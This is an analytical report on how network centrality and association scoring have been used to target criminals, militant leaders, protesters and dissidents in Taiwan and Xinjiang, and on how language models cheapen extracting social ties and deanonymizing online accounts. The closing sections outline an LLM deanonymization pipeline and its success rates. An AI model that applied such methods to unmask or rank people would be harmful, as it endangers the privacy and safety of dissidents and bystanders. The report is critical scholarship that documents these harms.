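When a person with many contacts is vaccinated, the virus can no longer pass through them, but they keep all their ties, so the people around them have no reason to form new ones that could spread it. When police arrest a drug courier, by contrast, the courier's partners lose money until they replace the courier.

In the kite network, removing Heather cuts Ike and Jane off from the other seven people. But Ike is only two hops from Fernando and may already know his name. If Ike contacts him, that one new tie reconnects everybody. Ike and Jane are then closer to four of the seven than they were before, and no further from the other three.

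Calculations on a fixed map ignore this kind of repair. According to *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability*, a study of a criminal network mapped by Brazil's federal police, that is reasonable if police make their next arrests before the network has settled into a new shape after the previous loss. The researchers could not estimate how long this takes because they had only a single snapshot of the network.

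Targeting hubs can fail even if nobody is replaced, because influence doesn't always spread like a virus. *Social dynamics with peer support on heterogeneous networks* (Balbás Gambra and Frey, 2011) simulates a population of citizens and mafiosi. Citizens are more likely to join the mafia if many of their contacts belong to it, and less likely if many are fellow citizens. Police occupy some of the ties between people, where they hinder recruitment and persuade members to leave.

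In this model, concentrating the police around hubs worked worse than placing them at random. A hub reaches many people but has no more influence on each of them than any other contact does. Guarding all of a hub's ties also uses up police, leaving large numbers of less connected people unprotected. The model is abstract. Its "mafia" could be any radical minority, and it doesn't include arrests.

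### Arrests in criminal networks

In 2014 Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot published simulations of illegal cannabis growing in the Netherlands that let the network recover after members were removed. Sloot had built the model at the police's request, according to Bloemink (2024). Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016) summarises the study. The researchers combined four years of police intelligence with arrest records from the same region. They also recorded people's roles, since growing cannabis requires coordinators, shops that sell equipment, and specialists who tamper with the electricity supply.

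Duijn and colleagues compared five ways of choosing whom to remove. Two targeted people in influential network positions, two targeted people with valuable skills or roles, and one was random. The simulated network then repaired itself according to one of three rules. None of the five strategies was effective, and some made the network more efficient, probably because the original network was poorly organised and nothing had forced it to improve. They still thought that persistent arrests could work in the long run, because a more efficient network is also easier for police to see. They found recently established networks easier to disrupt than older ones.

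Researchers can rarely compare a network before and after a real arrest, because police seldom keep collecting data once they have removed a central member. *Come at the king, you best not miss* (Berlusconi, 2021) studies an exception, Operation Cicala, an Italian investigation of a group that smuggled cocaine and hashish from Spain. In June 2009, after a miscommunication between two anti-mafia offices, one had a trafficker called N3 arrested while the other was still investigating his group. The second office kept tapping the group's phones for another year. N3 had the highest degree and betweenness in the network, and his transport company's trucks carried many of the drugs.

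| | 217 days up to the arrest | Next 197 days | Last 197 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the network | 63 | 68 | 55 |
| Ties | 146 | 110 | 91 |
| Average ties per person | 4.6 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Most ties held by one person | 26 | 19 | 18 |
| Drug consignments | 10 | 1 | 3 |

The rate of consignments fell by almost 80%. The group lost its Romanian suppliers and the use of N3's trucks, but it kept other contacts in Spain and began to smuggle drugs by car. Senior members dealt with fewer people directly, and one started to pass messages to buyers through an intermediary. The trafficking continued until police arrested most of the group in July 2010.

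N3's arrest may not explain the whole decline. Police had also seized half of the earlier consignments, and the number of phone calls had begun to fall in May, before the arrest. The police may have missed some later deals too. Even so, this network became slower and more cautious, whereas Duijn and colleagues' simulations predicted greater efficiency. Berlusconi suspects that simulations make replacements too easy to find, because real traffickers need people they can trust. Family ties helped hold the Cicala network together before and after the arrest.

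In a more recent Dutch model, people decide whether to commit crimes as well as whom to work with. van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2025), in *The Paradox of Intervention*, fitted it to police intelligence from 2006 to 2023. After an intervention, people could form new ties only with their contacts' contacts. Arresting those with the highest betweenness was one of the most effective ways to reduce crime, but the effect wore off. Some interventions produced a network that had fewer ties and more crime and would be harder for police to track. The University of Amsterdam's announcement of the published version, *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025), describes the result as smaller, more organised groups.

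van Elteren and colleagues give a real example of recovery. In 2020 police in France, Britain and the Netherlands made more than 800 arrests in Operation Venetic. Within months, Dutch authorities were seizing huge quantities of drugs in Rotterdam, and British drug markets quickly rebounded to record levels. Large seizures can also be a sign of better policing, so they are an imperfect measure of how much trafficking was going on.

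Other researchers have found that attacks can leave a network weaker in the long run. In *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, Duxbury and Haynie (2020) simulated attacks on an online drug market using records of 16,847 exchanges between 7,295 users. After an attack, the simulated users became more cautious and traded less often, and only with people they trusted, which made the network more vulnerable to the next attack. Removing the most important users was effective when the attack was large. When an attack could reach only a small part of the network, deleting many poorly connected users or flooding the market with misleading signals deterred more trade.

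Police operations may not remove the people a network analyst would choose. Between 2014 and 2016, Brazil's federal police raided a child abuse forum on the dark web. Requião da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues calculated in *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation* (2020) that the arrests damaged the network's connections about as much as removing people at random would have. Only 7.4% of users shared relevant content, and police would have had to target about 60% of those users to break the network up completely. The arrests may still have protected children.

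### Killing or capturing militant leaders

Studies of militant groups usually identify leaders by their position in the organisation, not by a centrality score. In 2009 the political scientist Jenna Jordan concluded that terrorist groups rarely collapse after losing their top leaders. Two studies published in 2012 reached more favourable conclusions about removing leaders.

Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* followed 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008 and analysed 204 cases in which a top leader was killed or captured. According to Jordan's *Article Review 15* (2012), groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end as groups that had not. But only about 30% of the groups that had lost a leader ended within two years, and Jordan pointed out that a collapse ten years later could easily have other causes.

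Price's result is compatible with Jordan's view that groups rarely collapse. Suppose losing a leader raises a group's chance of ending within two years from 7% to 28%. The group is then four times as likely to end but will still probably survive.

Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* compares successful and failed attempts to remove insurgent leaders, using 118 attempts in 90 campaigns. Johnston worried that comparing groups that lost a leader with groups that did not could mislead, because governments tend to catch leaders at turning points, when the government may already be winning or losing. Success depends partly on luck, such as whether a leader happens to be at home, so successful and failed attempts should be similar in other ways. After successful attempts, wars were more likely to end and governments were more likely to win. Insurgent attacks also became less frequent and violence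 less intense.

Jordan objected that a failed attempt can have effects of its own. A missed strike may kill civilians and give their relatives a motive for revenge, or it may teach the group to protect itself better. If failures strengthen groups, successes will look useful by comparison even if they achieve nothing. Johnston did not regard removing a leader as a strategy on its own and thought it more likely to help as part of a wider campaign.

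The studies also disagree because they measure different things. Johnston complained that earlier researchers had usually counted a removal as a success only if the group was quickly and decisively defeated, a standard that misses a gradual decline in attacks. Price studied terrorist groups, while Johnston studied insurgencies, which don't necessarily target civilians. Johnston's data ended in 2003, before most American drone strikes. Neither study covered the mid-level members whom the United States was also targeting by 2012.

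Studies disagree about how a group's age changes the effect of removing its leader. Jordan and Price both found that removal has little effect once a group is more than about 20 years old. Johnston found that the effect might be larger in older campaigns, but used a cutoff of ten years, so a 12-year-old insurgency counted as old. Jordan thought that narrower age ranges might have changed the result.

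Older groups may survive because they have had time to develop rules, sources of money and a way to choose successors. Hamas's leadership survived 81 targeting incidents, according to a review of Jordan's later book (NDU Press, 2023). Jordan attributes the group's survival to its bureaucracy, social services and community support. Johnston argues that the 1992 capture of Abimael Guzmán, the leader of Peru's Shining Path, crippled the group, while Jordan attributes its decline mainly to poor organisation and the loss of local support.

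It is also unclear how often removals provoke revenge. After the assassination of Yahya Ayyash, Hamas's chief bomb-maker, four bus bombings killed more than 50 people. But according to a summary of Johnston's study published by the Belfer Center, there is little evidence that killing or capturing insurgent leaders generally causes such violence.

### Protest and repression on networks

Protest movements differ from criminal groups because they need large numbers of ordinary people to join. Siegel, in *When Does Repression Work?*, modelled how people decide whether to take part while a government removes participants by killing, imprisoning or exiling them. Each person has a personal motivation, b, which does not depend on anyone else. They take part if

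b + c > 0

where c is the influence of the people they know. It starts at −1 and rises gradually towards 0 as more of their contacts join. Once it has fully adjusted, c is the share of contacts taking part minus 1. A person with b = 0.7 therefore joins when more than 30% of their contacts have joined. People with b above 1 always take part and start the movement, while those with b at or below 0 never do.

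In Siegel's model, the government removes participants either at random or in order of how many ties they have. Their ties disappear with them, and nobody forms new ones. Siegel ran the model on four types of network, usually with 1,000 people.

| Network | Structure | Effect of removing the best-connected participants first |
|---|---|---|
| Small world | Overlapping circles of friends, with some ties between distant people | Similar to random removal |
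| Village | Close-knit groups with few ties between them | Similar to random removal |
| Opinion leader | A few people with many followers | Very effective if leaders are divided, much less so if they all support the movement |
| Hierarchy | Leaders who influence followers through deputies | Similar to the opinion leader network, but united leaders are more vulnerable if followers strongly influence one another |

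Suppose one committed activist has six friends who know only the activist. Removing the activist ends the protest, whereas removing someone at random will probably take out one friend and leave the rest unaffected. If all seven know one another, the activist may recruit two friends before being removed, and those two can keep each other involved and recruit a third.

A movement is vulnerable when leaders are divided over it, because those who oppose it discourage their own followers from joining. When the government removes the leaders who do take part, the opponents keep their influence. If all the leaders support the movement, removing a few leaves many others to keep it going. A government can also stop a movement by removing the first participants before others have had time to respond.

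Siegel then let people become angry when someone they knew was removed, which raised their motivation. In an opinion leader network without united leaders, a little anger tripled participation when removals were slow, so that nearly everyone joined, and raised it sixfold when removals were fast. Leaders are attractive targets because they have many ties, but removing them angers many people for the same reason. In a village network, anger spread only if there were enough ties between villages.

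Siegel compares this with a 2005 study by Kaplan and colleagues, which found that Israel's killing of terror suspects increased recruitment and attacks. That is hard to reconcile with Johnston's finding that attacks became less frequent, although Johnston studied only top leaders, across many conflicts. Siegel's model can't resolve this disagreement, because Siegel assumed how angry people become instead of measuring it.

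Studies of real protests also disagree about whether repression reduces or increases protest. Backlash is one explanation, and *How social networks affect the repression-dissent puzzle* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2021) offers another. It simulates protests among 1,000 people on three types of network. In each round, the government removed a fixed share of the protesters, more often choosing those with many ties. Nobody in the simulation became angry at the repression, so it could only make a protest smaller.

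They then analysed random samples of these protests, as researchers do with protests reported in newspapers. Most samples showed that repression reduced protest or had no clear effect, but some showed an increase. Contradictory results were most common when the simulated repression was about as severe as in reality. Mixed results from real countries therefore do not prove that repression causes a backlash.

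Repression almost always worked once the government removed about 15% of protesters in each round. Deaths alone rarely reach that level. In 31 twentieth-century massacres of protesters, the average share killed was about 5%. Mass arrests could remove far more people, but the estimates of real repression covered only deaths and injuries. Repression succeeded least often on the network with the largest hubs, even though the government targeted hubs. Some protests there started with hundreds of participants, too many for the removals to stop.

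### When removal works, and what it costs

Removing central people is most likely to break up a young group that depends on one person and can't replace its losses quickly. Johnston gives the example of the JVP, a communist group in Sri Lanka that relied heavily on the skills and charisma of its leader, Rohana Wijeweera. It staged uprisings in 1971 and 1987, and both times the authorities defeated it soon after capturing him. But the group was able to rise again after the first defeat, so capturing a leader can end an uprising without ending the group for good.

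Removing central people is less likely to break up an organisation with established procedures and local support, or a drug trade profitable enough to attract new traffickers. Removal can backfire if it angers people who have many ties to others, or if the remaining members become better organised or harder to find.

Ineffective targeting can do more harm than effective targeting, because a government that hasn't broken up a movement has a reason to keep removing people. In Siegel's model, if a movement grows faster than the government can remove people, participation stays high while the removals continue. A centrality ranking makes it easy to choose more targets, since somebody always ranks first. If one in ten of the people chosen has no connection to the group, as the Israeli officers' figures for Lavender imply, every new round adds innocent victims.

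Repression can do terrible damage even when it succeeds. In one of Siegel's simulations, a government facing a movement in ten villages of 20 people removed 38 of the 200, starting with the best-connected participants. This kept participation to 11%, but more than half of those removed came from a single village, which disappeared entirely. The government had no rule that singled out any village, but protest spreads fastest among neighbours, so each removal left other participants in the same village as the next targets. Real governments have also killed people partly because of whom they knew, as Taiwan's did under martial law.

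## How have governments used social ties to find and punish dissidents?

Secret police have long treated a person's acquaintances as evidence against them. Under martial law, Taiwan's military courts were more likely to execute people who were closely connected to the leaders of the communist underground. In Xinjiang, in north-western China, police have investigated people because a relative got a new phone number or a sister called from abroad. The evidence doesn't show that either government ranked people by centrality. A satire set in colonial Boston is the best-known demonstration that such a ranking can identify a rebel.

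### Finding Paul Revere in seven membership lists

In June 2013, American officials defended the NSA's newly exposed surveillance by stressing that it gathered metadata, not the content of conversations. The sociologist Kieran Healy (2013) responded with *Using Metadata to Find Paul Revere*, written in the voice of a junior British analyst in 1772 who knows nothing about the American colonies. Revere was the Boston silversmith who rode out in April 1775 to warn that British troops were coming.

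Healy took the data from a book about Revere by the historian David Hackett Fischer, who had compiled membership lists for seven groups in Boston, including a Masonic lodge, two political clubs, the men of the Boston Tea Party and a list of London's enemies. The lists name 254 people but don't record their friendships or what they said, wrote or believed. Healy created the ties by counting how many groups each pair of people shared. Samuel Adams was on four of the lists and John Adams on two of the same four, so the tie between them has a strength of two. Gilbert Ash, who was listed only in the lodge, has no tie to either.

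Revere had by far the highest betweenness, with a score of 3,839. Thomas Urann came second with 2,185 and Joseph Warren third with 1,817. On eigenvector centrality Revere was fourth, a hundredth of a point behind three men who tied for first. (The transcribed data contained some errors. In a corrected version, for example, 16 people and not 20 belong to both the North Caucus and the list of London's enemies.)

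Han's historical study *The Other Ride of Paul Revere* (2009) supports the result. It concludes that Revere and Warren, who sent him on the ride, were bridges between parts of the movement that otherwise had little to do with each other. Han also used Fischer's data, so the study is a fuller reading of the same lists rather than an independent test.

The demonstration is weak evidence that the British could have caught Revere this way. The lists cover 1762 to 1775, according to the Wolfram Data Repository's *Paul Revere's Social Network in Colonial Boston*. An analyst in 1772 could not have had the Tea Party list, because the Tea Party took place in December 1773. Most of the groups were also political, and one list consisted of people whom somebody already regarded as enemies, so much of the work of finding suspects was done before Healy calculated anything. An analyst who started with every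 church, guild and tavern in Boston would have found many people who connected different groups, and most of them would have been harmless.

The ranking also misses important people. Samuel Adams, one of the main organisers of the resistance, is not in the top ten on any of the three measures that Healy reports, although he was on more than half of the lists. Another problem is that the network treats any two men on the same list as tied, even if they never met. Two members of a small club have probably met, but two men on the same list of enemies may have nothing in common except the opinion of whoever wrote it.

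In Healy's satire, a fictional analyst admits that the method might find misleading patterns and proposes to fix this by collecting more metadata. But the analyst is right that records that look innocuous one at a time, such as a lodge's membership list, can be combined to show who connects a movement, even if nobody on the lists says anything incriminating.

### Taiwan's White Terror

After losing the Chinese civil war, Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government retreated to Taiwan in 1949 and declared martial law. It knew little about the island, which Japan had ruled until 1945. By 1949 Chinese communists had set up more than 250 underground branches there, with over 2,000 members. The government's campaign against them, and later against other opponents, is known as the White Terror.

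Liu (2022), in *Dissent Networks, State Repression, and Strategic Clemency for Defection*, studied 7,266 people whom military tribunals in Taiwan tried between 1949 and 1991. The tribunals sentenced 14% of them (about 1,000 people) to death, 2% to life imprisonment and 70% to a fixed term, and found 14% not guilty. The records are available because Taiwan later became a democracy and compensated the victims. From 1999 to 2014, a foundation checked more than 10,000 claims against the official files, which led to the release of trial documents that the security agencies had never expected anyone to see.

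Liu read the verdicts and recorded who had led an organisation, who had turned themselves in, and who had recruited whom. The recruitment ties form a network, and the branch that Liu plots as an example looks like a family tree because members rarely knew anyone except the person who had recruited them and the people they had recruited.

Two numbers describe a defendant's place in this network. The first is how many people they had recruited, which is their degree if one counts only the ties that lead downwards. The second is how near they were to leaders:

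nearness of i to leaders = sum, over all leaders j, of w(i,j)

The weight w(i,j) decreases with the number of steps between i and j, so someone a leader recruited in person scores higher than that person's own recruits. Liu calls this "closeness", but it is association scoring with the leaders as seeds, not closeness centrality. Liu also calculated nearness to recruiters, giving more weight to recruiters who had brought in more people.

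Leaders were about three times as likely to receive a death sentence as comparable defendants. Recruiting five people nearly tripled the predicted risk, and recruiting more than 15 made execution almost certain. After accounting for the defendant's own role and alleged offences, Liu estimates that being one standard deviation nearer to leaders multiplied the odds of a death sentence by about 1.6, and being that much nearer to recruiters multiplied them by about 2.3. The courts were much more lenient with people who had joined an organisation but done nothing for it, many of whom had only attended a study group.

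People who turned themselves in were about a quarter as likely to die as those who did not. The law promised leniency to anyone whose information led to a successful crackdown, and the courts checked the information they received. In some verdicts, the court credited a defector with a series of arrests. In another case, the court increased a man's punishment because he had withheld names, including those of people he had recruited.

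Liu expected the government to reward the defectors who knew the most, and found that defectors close to leaders were the most likely to be spared. The best-supported part of this result is that defecting removed the extra danger of being close to a leader. The estimates also put well-connected defectors at lower risk than poorly connected ones, but only about 3% of the defendants had defected, and this difference is small enough to be due to chance. Defecting also removed the extra danger of being close to a recruiter, but did not lower the risk any further.

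The government did all of this with paper files and informers. The security agencies placed spies in government offices and civic groups, tortured prisoners, and compared the confessions of prisoners questioned separately. Each prisoner could supply names for the next arrests, a form of contact chaining. Liu finds that members stayed free for less time once the police had caught or won over somebody near them in the network. Nothing suggests that anyone in the government calculated network scores. Liu calculated them decades later, and the pattern they reveal may have arisen because judges, reading one file at a time, assumed that a leader's associates were more dangerous.

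The study's main weakness is that the same document supplies both a prisoner's sentence and their recruitment ties. A court that wanted to justify an execution had a reason to describe the prisoner as a leader's trusted recruit, and people under torture will name anyone. Liu checked the leaders against a leaked intelligence file, interviews with survivors and published case studies, and confirmed 176 of the 214. Using only the confirmed leaders gave broadly the same results. Liu could not check the recruitment ties in the same way, because survivors knew few people beyond their own contacts.

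Liu gives two reasons to trust the ties anyway. The police punished people whose confessions turned out to be false, and if the police had mostly chased invented connections, the real communists would have remained at large and the movement would not have collapsed. The second reason is less convincing, because a government that arrests enough people can destroy a movement even if many of the ties in its files are imaginary.

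Liu argues that the Nationalists killed leaders' associates as well as the leaders because they could not be sure they had caught everyone who mattered, and a close associate could take over or rebuild the group. Killing at random would have been another way to deal with this uncertainty, but it risked driving people into the opposition. In support of this explanation, Liu reports that the pattern did not persist after 1965, when the government had the island firmly under control. But the opposition had also changed by then. It consisted mostly of scattered campaigners for independence and democracy, so there were fewer leaders whose associates the government could target.

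The campaign largely wiped out the communist underground by the early 1960s. The structure that protected members from one another's confessions also made the network hard to repair, since a recruit who lost the one person above them had nobody else to turn to. Liu expects the same tactics to work less well against spontaneous protests or movements whose members have many ties to one another.

### Guilt by association in Xinjiang

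Police in Xinjiang can learn of many social ties from phones, checkpoints and official registers, whereas Taiwan's police needed a prisoner or an informer. Since late 2016 the Chinese government has detained Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang in what it calls vocational training centres. Credible estimates put the number held at up to a million people at a time. To help select them, the government uses the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a database that combines personal records with data from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations and electricity meters. The platform sends instructions about a person to police and other officials, who visit that person, fill in a form and say whether the person seems suspicious.

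Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) is based on a copy of the app that sends officials these instructions. A Berlin security company reverse-engineered the app for the organisation. Its code lists 36 types of people marked for special attention, along with many reasons for opening an investigation. Some depend on a person's ties and others only on their behaviour.

| Whom the app singles out | Basis |
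|---|---|
| Followers of people connected with six scholars and intellectuals, and followers of those followers | Contact chaining, over two hops |
| People linked to someone abroad, on the run or under special watch | Association, through a single tie |
| Relatives of someone who has a new phone number or left the country three days ago | Association, through a single family tie |
| People who have given up their smartphone | Behaviour |
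| Households that use an unusual amount of electricity | Behaviour |

The Xinjiang rules are simple ones of the form "if a, then b". Chicago's first Strategic Subject List at least added up a person's links, but in Xinjiang one link was enough to send an official to someone's door. The link didn't have to be to a criminal, and could be to a cousin who had changed phones.

Rules like this can quickly cover a large part of a population. Suppose the police begin with 1% of the people in a town, and each of them has 20 relatives and close contacts. If these circles don't overlap, 20% of the town is one hop from a suspect. The app has a category for relatives of people whom the IJOP already monitors, so each newly monitored person could bring their own relatives under monitoring.

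The app doesn't show how much more the central system did. Human Rights Watch had no password and never connected to the police servers, and it describes the central system as largely a black box. Police in Ürümqi, the regional capital, also had a program called ZhiPu that drew people's relationships and showed how interested the authorities were in each person. That sounds like a network map, and the police had the data for one, having collected 11.8 million phone call records and seven million phone contacts within two years. But the police files that mention ZhiPu contain little about it and don't show that it ranked people by centrality.

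Those files come from The Intercept's *Millions of Leaked Police Files Detail Suffocating Surveillance of China's Uyghur Minority* (2021), which describes one such instruction, an IJOP order to investigate a chat group that offered free travel. The group had more than 200 members from Muslim minorities, many of them relatives of prisoners. The police picked up one man, who had never heard of the group and had no criminal record. They wrote that he had "good behavior" and that they did not suspect him of anything. They confiscated his phone anyway and assigned an official to visit and watch his household, apparently because his eldest sister had invited another couple to an online religious discussion group five months earlier.

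Another report concerns a young woman whose school friend had gone to study at Stanford University and sometimes sent her messages. The police cleared her, noting that she took an active part in flag-raising ceremonies. In both cases, the police started with a social tie and then looked for a reason to be suspicious.

Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) examines a leaked spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture, the best evidence of how often ties led to detention. The spreadsheet names over 2,000 people whom officials detained between mid-2016 and late 2018, apparently after the IJOP had flagged them. Most had attracted attention because of their relationships or communications, or because they were related to, travelled with or stayed with someone under suspicion. The entry for one woman, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T, cites four calls in March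 2017, timed to the second, from a foreign number that her sister answered when researchers rang it.

Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining about 200 people on the list, but did not accuse any of them of committing or planning violence. About four in five were detained because they were related to someone who had shared forbidden material or was in detention on similar grounds.

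The spreadsheet is probably genuine. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the names as members of their immediate families, and many of the phone numbers are linked to accounts that appear to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu. It is harder to tell whether the stated reasons are the real ones. An official who had worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch that he and his colleagues filled arrest quotas with people who quarrelled with the neighbours, drank or seemed lazy. Later, the same officials grew tired of the constant checks, so they asked leading questions and ticked the box that said everything was fine. Officials could therefore use a computer's flag as an excuse for an arrest they needed to fill a quota, but at other times a flag had no consequences.

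The system also relied on informers. Between April 2017 and April 2019, police in Ürümqi received more than 400,000 reports through an app that encouraged state workers and ordinary residents to inform on others, according to the Xinjiang Documentation Project, which holds copies. This reliance on informers made Xinjiang more like Taiwan in the 1950s than the talk of big data suggests, although its police could also find out about phone calls that no informer had overheard.

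Many people came under suspicion without any tie to a suspect. *How China Targets Uighurs 'One by One' for Using a Mobile App*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, describes a leaked June 2017 order about Zapya, an app that sends files directly between phones. More than 1.8 million Uyghurs in Xinjiang used it. The order told officials to investigate them individually and to send anyone they could not clear to "concentrated training". Asked about the leak, the Chinese government called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news."

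Police in Ürümqi also compared the files on people's phones with a master list of forbidden ones. Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) examined more than 1,000 different files that had matched the list, on the phones of about 1,400 residents. It found that 57% of the files appear to be common religious material, such as readings from the Quran. Both searches look for an app or a file, so they would work just as well on people with no social ties.

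There is little public evidence on whether this surveillance found terrorists. The Chinese government says that its systems identify criminals precisely, but it has not published figures that would allow anyone to check. The leaked files contain occasional results. In a single week of 2018, police in one Ürümqi neighbourhood of about 30,000 people reported "No suspects" after searching 2,057 phones and scanning 935 faces.

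Even a count of suspects would be little help in measuring precision in the usual sense, because the authorities decided what a true case was. If having a sister abroad is itself an offence, everyone the system finds with a sister abroad counts as a true case. The authorities' definition could be broad. The Aksu list includes people whom officials described as generally untrustworthy, people with "complex social ties", and people considered suspicious because they were born after 1980.

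### Watching opponents of data centres

Police can also monitor a protest movement without looking at who knows whom. In December 2025, a fusion centre inside the Philadelphia Police Department warned that violent extremists were probably interested in attacking AI data centres. American authorities set up fusion centres after September 11, 2001 to share information between local, state and federal agencies. The warning went to the whole national network of fusion centres.

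Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained the document and reported on it in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*. Its writers had drawn on news reports and searched social media for hostile posts about data centres. They quoted an unnamed user who wanted to "burn down" the buildings, but also a Facebook meme and references to the science fiction novel *Dune*, in which humanity has revolted against thinking machines. They admitted they had no specific information about any plan to attack a data centre in the area, but they listed "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning protest and speech of a kind the US constitution protects, as a sign of danger from extremists. They also named three planned sites that might attract demonstrations.

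This is monitoring by topic. Sledge and Biddle don't describe a map of the activists, seeds or scores, so the case isn't evidence of centrality ranking or association scoring. The harm also differs, because a warning like this can lead officers across the country to treat opponents of a building project as potential terrorists. Pennsylvania had already had a similar case in 2010, when its governor, Ed Rendell, apologised after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for alarming reports on campaigners, including opponents of fracking.

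Reading posts could also be a first step towards the other methods. Police could treat someone who writes an angry post about a data centre as a seed, then list the people who reply or attend the same meeting. They would first have to identify the unnamed user and find out whom that person knew. For this, authorities in Taiwan relied on informers and interrogators, while those in Xinjiang relied on checkpoints, compulsory registration and house-to-house visits by officials.

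## How does capable AI lower the cost of mapping and ranking people?

Capable AI lowers the cost of mapping and ranking people mainly by doing work that used to need human readers. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can pick names and relationships out of documents and judge whether two online accounts belong to the same person. They make little difference to the cost of ranking, because ordinary software could already rank a large network in minutes.

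Turning a pile of posts or case files into a list of people to visit, arrest or kill takes seven stages of work.

| Stage | How people have done it | What a language model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Getting data | Xinjiang's police used checkpoints and compulsory registration | Little for closed records, more for public web pages |
| Extracting names and ties | Liu read the verdicts of Taiwan's military courts | Reads far more text than a person can, with errors |
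| Record linkage | American officers in Iraq had to learn how Iraqi names work | Compares people described in ordinary prose |
| Building the network | A battalion's intelligence officer drew links by hand in PowerPoint | Little, since software can already do it |
| Ranking | Krebs computed centralities for 37 people | Almost nothing |
| Interpreting | Analysts guessed who was Saddam Hussein's "chief of staff" | Can draft an explanation, which may be wrong |
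| Acting | Police and soldiers made visits, arrests and strikes | Nothing directly |

How much AI saves depends on the form of the data. The NSA's phone records and Chicago's arrest records were already structured, so nobody had to read them to find the ties between people. Interrogation reports, court verdicts and forum posts are text, and turning text into a network usually required someone who understood it.

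### Ranking was already cheap

A computer can find everyone's degree by going through the list of ties once. Betweenness looks much harder, since it involves the shortest paths between every pair of people. For a network of N people, the standard methods once took about N³ steps. In 2001 the computer scientist Ulrik Brandes published a faster algorithm. It starts from one person and works outwards hop by hop, counting the shortest paths to everyone else. Then it works back from the most distant people and gives each go-between a share of the credit. Doing this from every person in a network with M ties takes a number of steps roughly proportional to

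N × M

The main part of the Chicago co-arrest network that Green and colleagues studied had 138,163 people, who would share about 690,000 ties if each had ten. A computer that performs 100 million steps a second could find everyone's degree in about a hundredth of a second. Computing betweenness would take it about 16 minutes with Brandes's algorithm and about ten months with the older methods. For ten million people with ten ties each, Brandes's algorithm would take about two months on the same machine, but an analyst could split the work among many computers because the search from each person is independent of the others.

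### Reading names and ties out of documents

Scholars had valued social registers, old printed directories of wealthy families and their clubs, for more than half a century but seldom used them, because turning them into data was so laborious. *Relation Extraction Across Entire Books to Reconstruct Community Networks* (Cai, McQuade and colleagues, 2025) used these books to test language models. To produce reliable answers for the test, the team wrote separate programs, some of them 540 lines long, for most of the books and checked sample pages by hand.

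The models had to list every person's club memberships after seeing instructions and one worked example. The usual score for this task is F1, which combines precision and recall, here counted over ties instead of people:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Scores ranged from 54% to 96%, depending on the model, the book and the software that turned the scanned pages into text. All the models dated from 2024. In *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses*, Cai and O'Connor (2025) examined samples of the false ties and found that the models had invented a name outright in at most 4% of them. More often, the models had misspelled a name, run two names together or picked up the wrong name from nearby text. Most of these mistakes add nonexistent people to the network, which can distort anything calculated from it.

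A directory is an easy text because it lists the same facts about everyone. *Beyond Tables* (2026) tested newer models on more varied, computer-generated documents. OpenAI's GPT-4o found 47% of the relations in these documents, with a precision (the share of reported relations that were correct) of 63%. The later GPT-5.4 found 70%, with a precision of 80%. At GPT-5.4's rates, a set of files with 1,000 real ties would yield about 700 correct ties and 175 false ones.

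Investigators often need to combine facts from separate documents, such as one report that places a man in a village and another that names the village's landlord. In *HCRE* (2026), earlier systems built on small language models had F1 scores of 33–43% when they were given the relevant documents and 19–22% when they had to find them. A new method using a large language model beat the best earlier system by 2.4 points when the documents were provided.

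Court files are closer to what police would use. Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025), in *What Are the Facts?*, had a language model find the passage in Slovak criminal judgments that describes the crime. It matched the human answer about 90% of the time, compared with 34.5% for a simple search for typical phrases. But conventional search rules tailored to the layout of the judgments did just as well. Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, found that repeated runs of a model agreed with one another more than with the human answers. Running a model twice is therefore a poor way to check it, since it may make the same mistake both times.

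Long files also refer to one person in several ways, such as by full name, nickname or role. *LINK-KG* (Meher, 2025) mapped human smuggling networks from legal documents with a system that tracks these references through each file. The system produced 45% fewer duplicate people and other entities than earlier methods, and 32% fewer irrelevant ones. More than half of the duplicates remained, and duplicates split a smuggler's ties among separate entries in the network.

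Even with these errors, models can process far more text than human readers can. *A City of Millions* (2025) presents 70,509 social networks that language models extracted from works of fiction and non-fiction. It reports that the best models were costly and that there was no good way to check the networks' accuracy, partly because a social network in a book depends on who is telling the story. Police files have the same problem, since the narrator may be an informer or a frightened prisoner.

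An agency that wants to keep its files secret may prefer a model small enough to run on its own computers. In *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026), the best of eight such models had F1 scores of only about 50% with basic instructions.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

To find out who wrote an anonymous post, police need to link the account to a real person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) is the most detailed test of whether AI can do this. The researchers found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, which show their real names and jobs. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent, a language model that can search the web and decide what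 to look up next.

The agent correctly named 226 people, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times, so its precision was 90%. It gave no answer in nearly all the other cases. Each profile cost $1 to $4, and the agent took minutes to do what could take a human investigator hours.

To find out which part of the work the models had improved, the team built a second system with four stages:

1. **Extract.** A model summarises what a person's posts reveal, such as their work and interests.
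2. **Search.** Software compares the summaries and retrieves the most similar candidates.
3. **Reason.** A model studies the shortlist and picks the likeliest match, or none.
4. **Calibrate.** The system rates its confidence in each match, so that its user can discard the doubtful ones.

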